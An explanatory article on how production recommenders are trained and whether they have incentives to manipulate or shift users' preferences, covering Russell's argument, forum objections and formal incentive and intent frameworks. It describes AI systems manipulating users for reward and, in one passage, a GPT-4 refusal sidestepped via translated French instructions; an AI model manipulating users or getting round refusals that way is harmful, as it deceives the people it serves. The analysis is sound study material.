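# Do production recommender systems have, and act on, an incentive to change what their users want?

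## How a production recommender is built and trained

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large catalogue, using predictions learned from past behaviour. Recommenders choose the videos, posts and products that billions of people see. According to a well-known argument, a recommender rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users so that they click more. Whether the recommenders that companies run have this incentive, and whether they act on it, depends first on what engineers train the parts of the system to do.

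Suppose a recommender shows a viewer a video from a clock repair channel she has never heard of, and she watches to the end. A month later she follows the channel and watches it most days. The recommender helped change what she watches, but it is not obvious that her taste changed.

### From a request to a ranked list

When the viewer opens the app, her phone sends a request to the company's servers. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has to answer more than 400,000 such requests a second, each in under half a second, according to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). By the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) note in *Agentic AI*. No large model can score a catalogue that size in that time, so engineers build a funnel, in which methods that use little compute discard almost everything and methods that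 use more rank the rest.

The funnel starts with candidate retrieval. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a common design for it, the two-tower network. One neural network turns what the company knows about the user into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. A separate network does the same for each item. Training moves a user and an item closer together if the user engaged with the item, so the items nearest to a user make good candidates. X, formerly Twitter, finds posts from strangers this way and adds recent posts from accounts the user follows, according to the description it published with its code in May (X, 2026). The clock video might get through this stage because people with viewing histories like hers have watched it.

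For each remaining candidate, a larger model then predicts how likely she is to take various actions. X's description lists fifteen, including a like, a reply, a share, a click, a video view, a block and a report. A video service would also predict watch time. Most of the probabilities are small. According to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

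A feed needs a single order, so the system has to reduce these predictions to one number per item. It does this with a value model, a formula whose weights engineers set. The one that Meta describes for Instagram is a weighted sum:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

V is the item's score. Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react in a particular way, such as with a click, a like or a request to see less of the same, and each w is the weight the company attaches to that reaction. Requests to see less and other unwelcome reactions have negative weights, which lower the score. Companies rarely publish the weights. X did so on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The other values here are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. They come from a weaker source, *A Like Is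 Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI.

Each of these weights multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will react in a given way, not the number of reactions the post has already had. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.06. A provocative post with a 2% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.11, so it ranks above the photo. If the model also gives the provocative post a 0.03% chance of a report, its score falls to about 0.04 and the photo ranks higher. Engineers can change such an outcome by changing the weights, without retraining the model. Mick, a private user who follows X's code releases, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from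 −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September.

X is more open about its recommender than its competitors are, but it doesn't disclose everything. Researchers criticized an earlier release in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release still leaves out the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

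A last set of rules adjusts the order. On X, for example, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, so that one prolific account does not fill the feed. The app then displays the list and logs what it showed and what the viewer did. The next model learns from this log, which has no reactions to the videos that the system left out.

### Three kinds of learner

A company may care most about whether the viewer still uses the app next month. The Knight Institute essay points out that there is no good way to connect that outcome to the choice of a single post, whereas a click or a like arrives within seconds for every item on the screen. The horizon is how far ahead results count towards the credit given to a recommendation, and it differs between kinds of learner.

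**Supervised predictor.** This learner fits the reactions in the log. For clicks, engineers usually train it to minimise the log-loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

N is the number of logged showings, and i identifies one of them. yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. pᵢ is the probability of a click that the model computes from the user's history and the item, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model. A confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. If the model predicts a 5% chance of a click, the loss is about 3.0 when the user clicks and about 0.05 when they don't. On average, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. The formula has no term for what the user does afterwards, and it doesn't reward clicks themselves, since a click and a non-click that were predicted equally well add the same amount to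 the loss.

Companies also monitor how accurately these models predict. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes two measures used for Instagram's models. Calibration is the ratio of the predicted click rate to the actual one, and should be 1. Normalised entropy is the model's log-loss divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the average click rate, and lower is better.

**Contextual bandit.** A predictor only forecasts, and some other part of the system has to choose. A contextual bandit does the choosing. It picks an item given a context, observes the reward, and tries to make the average immediate reward as large as possible:

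J(π) = E[ r(x, a) ], with x drawn from D and a drawn from π(· | x)

Here x is the context (who the user is, what she has just watched), a is the item, and r(x, a) is the reward, for instance 1 for a click. π is the policy, which sets each item's probability of being shown in that context. E is the average over many showings. D is the distribution of contexts. The formula treats D as fixed, which assumes that what the learner shows tonight has no effect on tomorrow's contexts.

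A bandit also has to explore, which means showing some items with uncertain rewards to learn what those rewards are. If nobody like our viewer has ever been shown a clock video, the system can't learn from the log whether she would enjoy one. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code includes a simple bandit for posts with few views, though it is off by default. It draws a plausible like rate for each candidate from a probability distribution and promotes the post with the highest draw, so posts with uncertain rates are sometimes promoted.

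**Reinforcement learner.** Reinforcement learning drops the assumption that tomorrow's contexts are independent of today's choice. The learner tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards over a sequence of recommendations:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

r₀ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. The average now runs over whole sequences, in which each item shown may alter the situation in which the policy chooses the next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the horizon. With γ = 0.9 a click ten recommendations later counts for 35% of a click now, and a click fifty recommendations later for half of one per cent. With γ = 0.99 the click fifty steps away still counts for about 60%. At γ = 0 only r₀ is left, and the objective is again that of the bandit.

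In the clock channel example, a click predictor learns from the first evening that people like this viewer tend to click on this video. A bandit gets its reward when she clicks. A reinforcement learner with a long horizon could also credit that first video with part of the month of daily viewing that followed, whatever the reason for that viewing.

### Retraining and A/B tests

Companies retrain these models repeatedly, using new rows from the log to update the parameters, and the updated model then takes over the recommendations. Meta wrote in 2023 that it could retrain the Explore rankers every hour. Getting an updated model from training into service took a further three to six hours across Meta in 2021–2022, but since 2024 the fastest updates have taken about a minute, according to At Scale Conference's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025). Recommendations can also change without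 retraining. The viewer's recent history is an input to the model, so her next page of videos can change as soon as she finishes the clock video, without any change to the parameters. Retraining changes how the model treats everyone with a history like hers. It also creates a feedback loop, the retraining loop, because the model's own recommendations determined which reactions the log could contain.

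Companies use A/B tests to decide whether a new version replaces the old one. A company randomly assigns most users to the current system and a small share to the new version, then compares the two groups' averages after some days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new version. The test measures behaviour, such as time in the app, rather than how well the model predicts. Kuaishou, for instance, credits OneRec with raising time in its main app by 0.54%. Engineers also use online experiments to set the value model's weights. Meta describes an automated search in which engineers choose a goal metric and how far they will let other metrics worsen, and the software tries settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. So a company can keep a component because of what users did over several weeks, even if the component's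 own training loss covers only one click.

### Why "the algorithm" rarely has one objective

Meta reported in 2025 that Instagram runs more than 1,000 machine-learning models. Some rank videos, while others order the comments under a post or identify important notifications. Models within a single funnel also have different objectives. In Explore, the two-tower network in the retrieval stage learns to predict engagement. The lightweight ranker after it learns to predict which posts the heavier ranker will put at the top, rather than how a user will react. The heavier ranker predicts the user's reactions, and the value model, which doesn't have to be trained, combines those predictions.

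OneRec is an attempt to replace such a funnel with a single model, and in 2025 it handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests. Its training still mixes kinds of learning, starting with a supervised phase in which the model learns to generate the videos that users watched among those the older recommender had shown them. The OneRec Team added reinforcement learning because it thought a model trained to fit the old system's choices could not get far beyond them. The model generates 512 videos for each user in a 1% sample, and a separate reward model gives each video a score that combines the user's likely reactions. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that scored above the average for that user's 512.

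That second phase uses reinforcement learning methods, but its formula credits each video only for its own score, with no discounted rewards from later recommendations. Its horizon is therefore closer to that of a contextual bandit than to that of the discounted sum above. This means readers can't tell from a company's use of the term "reinforcement learning" whether its system has any reason to plan ahead.

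### Information, mood, habit and preference

A recommender can change what a user does in several ways, only some of which change what she wants. Here, a preference shift is a change in what a user would choose from the same options with the same information. If our viewer would have picked the clock channel a month ago had someone described it to her fairly, the recommender gave her information and her preferences did not change. Mood can affect her choices for a short time. She might choose a restful video tonight because the previous one upset her, and choose differently in the morning. A habit is a response to a cue, such as opening the channel every day at breakfast, and it can persist even if she would pick something else when she stopped to think. Her preferences have shifted if she now chooses clock videos over the cooking videos she used to favour, knowing as much about both as she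 did then.

The boundaries are not sharp. Twenty clock videos teach her what the channel is like and may also give her a taste for it, with no clear point where one effect ends and the other begins. Similarly, according to the Knight Institute essay, exploration (showing people new types of content) lets the algorithm learn whether they are interested and perhaps leads them to acquire new interests.

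All of these changes can leave the same entries in the log, such as a click, a long view or a follow. After a follow, these entries can become more frequent even if nothing else about the viewer changes. On X, following an account adds its recent posts to the candidates and exempts its original posts from a rule that cuts the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by a quarter. If a video service works in a similar way, she will watch more clock repair simply because the service shows her more of it.

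## The argument that click-maximising algorithms change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about the danger of building machines that pursue the wrong objective. He gave the algorithms that select social media content as an existing example of such machines. Ashton and Franklin (2022) cite his passage as the origin of their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

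Murray quotes most of the passage in *Algorithms That Change Us*. Russell observes that companies typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He thinks an algorithm can do this better by changing the user's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by finding out what she likes and supplying it, because it can then show her items she is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, though he allows that there may be some category of articles that die-hard centrists reliably click on. He concludes that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its own reward. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO.

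A recommender can get more clicks from users whose choices it can predict. Suppose two viewers would each click on 10% of the videos in a catalogue. One clicks on everything about clock repair and nothing else, while the other's choices follow no pattern that the recommender can detect. The recommender can fill the first viewer's page with clock videos and get a click on nearly all of them. The second viewer clicks on about one video in ten, whatever it shows her. If the recommender could turn her into someone like the first viewer, it would get about ten times as many clicks from her, even though she would like no more videos than before. Predictability is not enough by itself, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. The viewer also doesn't have to become politically extreme, since a devotion to clock repair would be enough.

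### How Russell has restated the claim

Russell was more cautious in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2022) published. Asked how AI drives polarisation, he answered that "we actually don't know", because social media companies don't share their records of trillions of interactions a week. He called outsiders' analyses suggestive but not conclusive. He still said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He thought the companies probably hadn't intended this, though the revenue gave them a reason to leave the algorithms alone.

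Russell also described the objective differently in the World Economic Forum interview. In the book, the algorithm maximises the probability of a click on the items presented, which could describe a contextual bandit. In the interview, it is a reinforcement learner with a long horizon. It learns a policy that maximises the long-term rate of clicking, so it may pass over the item most likely to get a click now. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a third-party summary of an undated interview with Russell, also describes reinforcement learning, with the user's brain as the environment that the policy reshapes. The later version gives a clearer reason for an algorithm to change its users, but it applies to fewer recommenders. Kuaishou's OneRec, for instance, uses reinforcement learning methods but doesn't credit a video for anything that happens after it.

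Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders manipulate users. He cited *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored. He appealed to common sense for the link between extreme views and predictability, and said that the companies' secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments that could test the hypothesis. He had dropped the qualification by December, when he told a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies", and referred to the July testimony for his sources.

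Russell has made the same core claim since 2019, though with more confidence on some occasions than others. He has become more specific about his evidence, which consists of theory and simulations, and has not claimed to have observed the behaviour inside a company's recommender.

### Five premises

For Russell's conclusion to be true of the recommenders that companies run, five things have to hold:

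1. Recommendations can shift users' preferences.
2. Users whose preferences have shifted in some direction yield more reward, such as more clicks.
3. Training credits the learner for the reward that the shift produces.
4. The learner can find the strategy of shifting users in noisy data.
5. Recommenders in use have found this strategy and follow it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about people, and researchers could test them without knowing how any recommender works. Premises 3 and 4 are about algorithms. An engineer could often settle the question of credit by reading the training objective, but whether a learner finds the strategy also depends on its data and on how it explores. Premise 5 is about deployed systems, so someone would have to examine one to establish it. If the two premises about people are true, a recommender can gain by changing its users, but it doesn't follow that any recommender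 does so.

In Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell said that anything an AI system does will have some effect on human preferences, and that nobody knows how to separate reasonable changes from unreasonable ones. The argument also requires these changes to be large enough to matter and predictable enough for a learner to exploit. Russell thinks they can be large because of repetition. He told the World Economic Forum that a person nudged hundreds of times a day for days on end can move a long way in beliefs, preferences and opinions.

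Simulations are most useful for testing the premises about algorithms. A researcher can create artificial users whose tastes respond to what they see, train a recommender on them and check whether it learns to exploit that response. But the researcher has to decide how the artificial users respond, so a successful simulation shows what a recommender would do if real people responded the same way.

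In the 2019 passage, Russell moves from the premises about people to the conclusion about deployed systems by comparing the algorithm with "any rational entity". A perfectly rational agent that wanted long-term clicks would find every strategy that raises them, but a real recommender finds only strategies that its data reveal and its training rewards. In making the comparison, Russell therefore assumes the two premises about algorithms without arguing for them. In his July 2023 testimony he went further and said that recommenders maximise engagement by manipulating users, not by learning to provide suitable content. This doesn't follow even if all five premises are true, because a recommender could serve a viewer's present tastes and change them at the same time.

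### Objections and replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

zdgroff (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence that Russell was right, in a post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that existing ones did, because making people more predictable seemed hard. He thought any gain from it would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already wanted to click on.

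Another commenter suggested that long exposure could change people. In reply, zdgroff argued that a single video is unlikely to lead someone to watch a great many more, so the recommender would have to keep recommending the same kind of content. It would collect clicks on those videos as it did so. He expected these clicks to count for far more than any later change in the viewer's behaviour, and said he would find it quite scary to be wrong.

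The noise matters less the more data the learner can pool. Suppose a series of videos raises viewers' later click rate from 5% to 5.1%. By a common rule of thumb, a statistician would need about 760,000 logged showings in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if every showing were independent. No single viewer produces that much data, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users does. The learner's problem is still harder than the statistician's, because the viewer may have seen thousands of other items between a video and a click two weeks later, and the learner has to work out which items affected the click.

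A recommender may gain more clicks by serving a viewer's present tastes than by changing them, but this objection is weaker than it looks because the smaller gain can still affect which video is shown. If two videos are almost equally likely to get a click tonight, a small difference in later clicks could decide which one a long-horizon learner shows. A catalogue of hundreds of millions of items contains many such near ties. The objection still suggests that any steering would be slight at each step, and therefore hard to notice.

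A commenter called nora defended Russell, arguing that there is strong pressure towards changing users' preferences if those preferences are malleable in the way he describes and the algorithms are strong enough to detect this. She thought both conditions were probably met. They cover the premises about people and the learner's ability to find the strategy, but not whether training credits the learner for later clicks. Without that credit, training gives even a very strong learner no incentive to use what it detects.

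Flodorner, another commenter, offered the only evidence in the thread about that credit. Facebook had at least experimented with adjusting its notifications using a deep reinforcement learning method that can take later rewards into account. Flodorner thought such a system could in theory have an incentive to change users' preferences, depending on what information about users it received, and this made Flodorner more concerned. But it was unclear whether a contextual bandit would have worked as well, and the experiment covered notifications, not the choice of posts or videos.

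zdgroff had a separate objection, about what counts as a change in preferences. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel she has never seen, she may become more likely to click on its later videos. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to introduce people to channels that lead to a lot of further watching. She has learned that the channel exists, though, and may want exactly what she wanted before. He read Russell as claiming that algorithms change what people want when their information stays the same.

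Ozzie Gooen replied that preferences are hard to separate from information, and asked which of the two a disagreement about abortion would involve. He pointed to many anecdotes of people becoming more extreme after watching or reading the news. If news outlets can do this, he argued, a recommender that directs people to such outlets can contribute to it. He acknowledged that his account differs from Russell's, since the persuasion comes from the media source and the algorithm needs no new mechanism. Gooen's account supports the premise that recommendations can shift preferences, but leaves open whether training rewards the shift.

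Learning about the new channel doesn't count as a preference shift under the definition used here. Whether the viewer has learned something or acquired a taste matters for judging whether she has been harmed, but it matters less for predicting what the recommender will do, because an algorithm rewarded for later clicks is rewarded in either case.

### The side-effect explanation

The commenter reallyeli suggested a simpler explanation of why people might become more extreme. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. Watching it makes some of them more extreme, so they click on more of it, and the cycle repeats. A myopic learner, which gets credit only for the immediate result of each recommendation, could produce this cycle. It picks the item most likely to get a click now, and the drift in users' views is a side effect that plays no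 part in the choice. zdgroff also preferred this explanation and said he couldn't work out why Russell rejected it.

The two explanations can predict the same feed and the same change in users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing an angry political video yields an average of 0.06 clicks now and another 0.01 later, because some viewers acquire a taste for such videos. A calm report on the same subject yields 0.04 now and nothing extra later. A myopic learner compares 0.06 with 0.04, while a learner with a long horizon compares 0.07 with 0.04. Both show the angry video, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they recommend.

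Suppose instead that the angry video yields 0.03 clicks now and 0.02 later. The myopic learner shows the calm report, which yields 0.04 clicks now. The long-horizon learner shows the angry video because its total is 0.05. Here the change in the viewer determines the choice, as Russell's argument requires. An observer would need to find cases like this, in which a recommender gives up clicks now for later clicks from a changed user. Reallyeli proposed offering an algorithm such a choice, but did not know whether suitable content existed.

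Reallyeli first asked whether the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally". SamClarke objected that it isn't clear what it would mean for a current model to intend anything, and argued that the model's intentions don't matter if changing users is a good way to minimise the loss in training. Reallyeli then dropped the word and asked whether training would have selected a model that showed less extreme political content if such content did not make people's views more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that training would have selected the same model, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term, but admitted that the guess might be wrong. The side-effect explanation depends on how many clicks such content gets from people who are not yet extreme, and nobody in the thread had data on that.

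In the first calculation, the answer to reallyeli's question is no for both the myopic and the long-horizon learner. Both would still show the angry video if it changed nobody, because it gets more immediate clicks than the calm report. In the second, the long-horizon learner would switch to the calm report if the video changed nobody. The test gives such a clear result only for a single round of training on the same users. Over many rounds, a myopic recommender would also end up showing less extreme content if nobody changed, because fewer people would have acquired a taste for it and the later logs would contain fewer clicks on it.

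## What it means for a system to have an incentive and to act on it

A recommender that changes its users as a side effect can show the same videos as one that changes them to get later clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, offer a vocabulary for describing such differences without attributing desires to software.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

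In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's performance, such as its accuracy or reward. The incentive is revealed if the learner would show the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner does show the behaviour.

One of their examples is a recommender that gains by driving away users who are hard to predict. Suppose engineers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. To use invented numbers, say it is right 90% of the time about sports fans and 50% of the time about people with scattered tastes. If the groups are the same size, its average is 70%. If half of the people with scattered tastes then give up on the app, the average rises to about 77%, although the predictions have not improved for anyone. The incentive depends on the measure, however. If the company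 counted total clicks instead, it would lose the departing users' clicks.

This incentive can be present but hidden from a myopic learner. Every row in its training log comes from someone who opened the app, and the loss for that row doesn't depend on who opens the app next week. Training therefore doesn't favour settings that drive people away, even if those settings would raise next month's accuracy. Similarly, an ordinary supervised model would score better if it fitted the test set, but it can't learn to do so because engineers keep those examples out of training so they can use them to check the model.

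A hidden incentive still exists, and a later change in the training method can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues found this when they added an outer process that compared whole learners and copied the better ones.

An incentive can also be revealed but not pursued. The model may be too weak, or have too little data, to work out which recommendations drive people away, or other ways of raising accuracy may bring larger gains. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that training can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If researchers find that a recommender drives nobody away, it is therefore hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden or the model is too weak to pursue it. In the second case, a larger model trained on more data may start to drive people away.

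A behaviour can also occur without an incentive. A recommender might lose people with scattered tastes just because it serves them badly. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding or removing an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues think this is often for the best, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change what people want.

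Their definition of "pursued" is too broad for Russell's argument, which is about why the recommender behaves as it does. Taken literally, the definition covers any learner that shows the rewarded behaviour, including one that loses its unpredictable users by accident.

### The path through the user's preferences

A causal influence diagram shows how a decision can affect a reward. It has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for every other relevant variable. A solid arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A dashed arrow into a square shows the information available for that decision.

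In the diagram for a single recommendation, the square is the video and the diamond is the click. Solid arrows run from the video and the viewer's present preferences to the click, since both affect whether she clicks. A dashed arrow runs from her viewing history to the video. The video may also change what she wants later, so another solid arrow runs from the video to a circle for her later preferences. No arrow leaves that circle, because the only click in the diagram has already happened.

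Now add a second video and a second click, and count both clicks as reward. Her later preferences affect the second click, so the diagram contains a path that was missing before:

first video → later preferences → second click

Adding the second video also opens a path through the log. The viewer's reaction to the first video is recorded there, which helps the system choose a second video she will like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) regard paths that run only through recorded behaviour as safe and intended, and paths through the user's preferences as undesirable. To show why preferences need their own circle, they describe two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos.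 Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has one over a variable if its decision can affect its reward by way of that variable. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ]

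U is the total reward, c is the information available to the system when it decides, and X is the variable in question, here the viewer's later preferences. X_d is the value X would have taken if the system had made decision d instead. U(X_d) is the total reward if X took that value and everything else stayed as it was under the optimal policy.

In the previous section's invented example, the popular angry video gets 0.06 clicks now and 0.01 later, while the calm report gets 0.04 now. A system rewarded for all these clicks shows the angry video, for an expected total of 0.07. If the viewer then had the preferences she would have had after the calm report, and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 0.06. Because the totals differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive over her preferences. If the reward covers only the immediate click, the same substitution leaves the expected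 reward at 0.06, so the system has no such incentive.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a diagram has no path from the decision through a variable to the reward, the system has no instrumental control incentive over that variable, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If there is such a path, some probabilities and rewards would produce the incentive, but the system's actual ones may not. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive more firmly than it can establish one, and it doesn't measure an incentive's strength.

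The result also depends on what counts as one decision in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues treat a series of posts as one decision, so in their diagram a single decision affects clicks through the user's opinions. A page of ten videos that a viewer watches in order could work the same way. Even a single thumbnail can arouse her curiosity before she clicks, so the diagram for one recommendation can include a path through her momentary state of mind, though not through her lasting preferences.

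Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided the model's predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts on those opinions.

### Four claims about recommenders and their users

People who argue about recommenders often run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

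Researchers could test whether a recommender changes its users by comparing people who receive its recommendations with similar people who don't. The result would not show whether the change brings the recommender any reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method that removes the incentive to control users' preferences, but warn that the resulting system may still change those preferences systematically as a side effect.

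A recommender has an incentive to change its users if it would gain by changing them. It can have this incentive and still change nobody, perhaps because its training hides the incentive. It can also change people a great deal without having an incentive to do so. For example, a feed that left its viewers bored with video would change them and lose clicks.

**Training or testing selected the recommender because it changes its users.** Suppose a company compares two versions and keeps the one whose users watch more after a month. If they watch more because that version gave them a taste for long series, the company selected it because it changes users, even if nobody there knows this. If they watch more because the videos load faster, any change in their tastes played no part in the selection.

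The claim that a recommender manipulates its users can mean different things. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation by AI systems, but they identified four criteria that definitions draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises reward or lowers loss during training. In their view, an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, since the system may not act on it. It is not strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

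Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to tying manipulation so closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can be manipulative without being hidden. Most recommenders are covert to some degree, since a viewer may know that software chooses her videos without knowing why it chose a particular one.

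Whether a feed harms a user depends on what would have happened otherwise. The alternative might be random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and the user could be better off with the feed than with one of these but worse off than with another. Not every definition of manipulation includes harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

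Intent is the hardest criterion to apply to a trained model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or what effects people could foresee. This may help a court decide who is responsible, but it doesn't explain why the model chose a particular video. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this definition implies nothing about minds and does not excuse the designers. They argue that without the intent criterion, a system would count as manipulative if, while exploring at random, it once did something covert and harmful that was rewarded.

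*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test that requires no access to the system's internals. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would be just as good for it. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

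The same reasoning applies to a recommender with a long horizon. An unpopular angry video yields 0.03 clicks now and 0.02 later, so its total of 0.05 beats the calm report's 0.04. If the viewer were certain to acquire the taste for angry videos whichever item she saw, the calm report would yield 0.06 and the recommender would switch to it, so it was showing the angry video in order to change her. With the popular angry video, the same guarantee raises the calm report's total only to 0.05, still below the video's 0.07. The recommender keeps showing the video, so by this simple test the change in the viewer is a side effect.

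Ward and colleagues refine the test to cover agents that act for several reasons, and this changes the answer for the popular video. If the calm report were also guaranteed 0.06 immediate clicks, the recommender would still choose the video because of the extra 0.01 from the change in the viewer. The change therefore counts as one of two reasons for showing the video, even though the recommender would have shown it without that reason.

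The test can mislead if the guarantee alters something else. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added words may have alerted GPT-4 to the subject, but a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user. The test also assumes that the system adapts when circumstances change, but a recommender with fixed parameters may keep showing the angry video until engineers retrain it. For such a model, the test must also cover the training process.

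### Three cases

Clickbait can annoy people without changing what they want. Suppose a headline promises an astonishing discovery inside an old clock. The viewer clicks, finds nothing and leaves, and the next day she would make the same choices as before. A recommender rewarded for clicks has an incentive to show her the headline, and even a myopic learner can act on that incentive, but the recommender has no incentive here to change her preferences. It may still be manipulating her, since the headline aroused her curiosity to get the click, misled her and wasted her time. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that incentives within a single step partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts. They note that companies have had to deliberately rank such posts lower, and take this as some evidence that recommenders can learn manipulative behaviour and may have done so. They also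 acknowledge that network dynamics and supply and demand probably explain part of the spread.

A course recommendation can create a lasting interest that the student is glad to have. Suppose an education site suggests an introduction to statistics to a history student, who enjoys it and takes five more statistics courses over two years. Suppose also that her preferences have changed, and she hasn't merely learned what statistics is like. The site gains from the later enrolments, and its recommender may have learned to suggest the introduction because of them, yet few people would call this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a system that orders maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not try to change what students believe. They suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the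 change. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the system has already changed the person's preferences.

A feed can harden political views while giving people what they already like. Suppose a viewer with mild opinions enjoys combative commentary, and after a year of it she holds stronger opinions and watches more of it. The feed has changed her and may have gained by doing so. Her viewing history doesn't show whether that gain affected its recommendations, since a myopic recommender could have shown her the same videos. The influence is probably covert, because she believes the feed is only following her tastes. Whether it has harmed her depends on how her opinions would have developed otherwise and on whether stronger opinions are worse. People will disagree about whether they are worse, depending on their politics.

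### The counterfactual test

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates users' opinions in order to raise their long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if the system can influence users' preferences in a way that raises its expected reward. To decide whether a recommender exploits this possibility, they compare two policies. One, π, is the policy that training produced. The other, π′, is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation s,

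π(s) ≠ π′(s)

This definition suits a reinforcement learner trained in a fixed environment. It works less well for a myopic recommender that a company retrains on its own logs. As the previous section explained, such a recommender would also show less extreme content if nobody's tastes changed, so π and π′ would differ even though training never credited a video for changing anyone.

For Russell's claim, a better comparison leaves the change in users as it is and removes only the reward for causing it. Viewers still acquire the taste, but the video that gave it to them gets no credit for the later clicks it leads to. Without that credit, the unpopular angry video is worth 0.03 and the calm report 0.04, so the recommender would switch to the calm report. It was therefore acting on an incentive to change the viewer. The popular angry video is still worth 0.06, so the recommender would still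 choose it. A myopic learner never counted the later clicks, so its policy stays the same. For a version that a company chose in an A/B test, the equivalent is to subtract the extra viewing that came from changed tastes and ask whether the company would still have chosen it.

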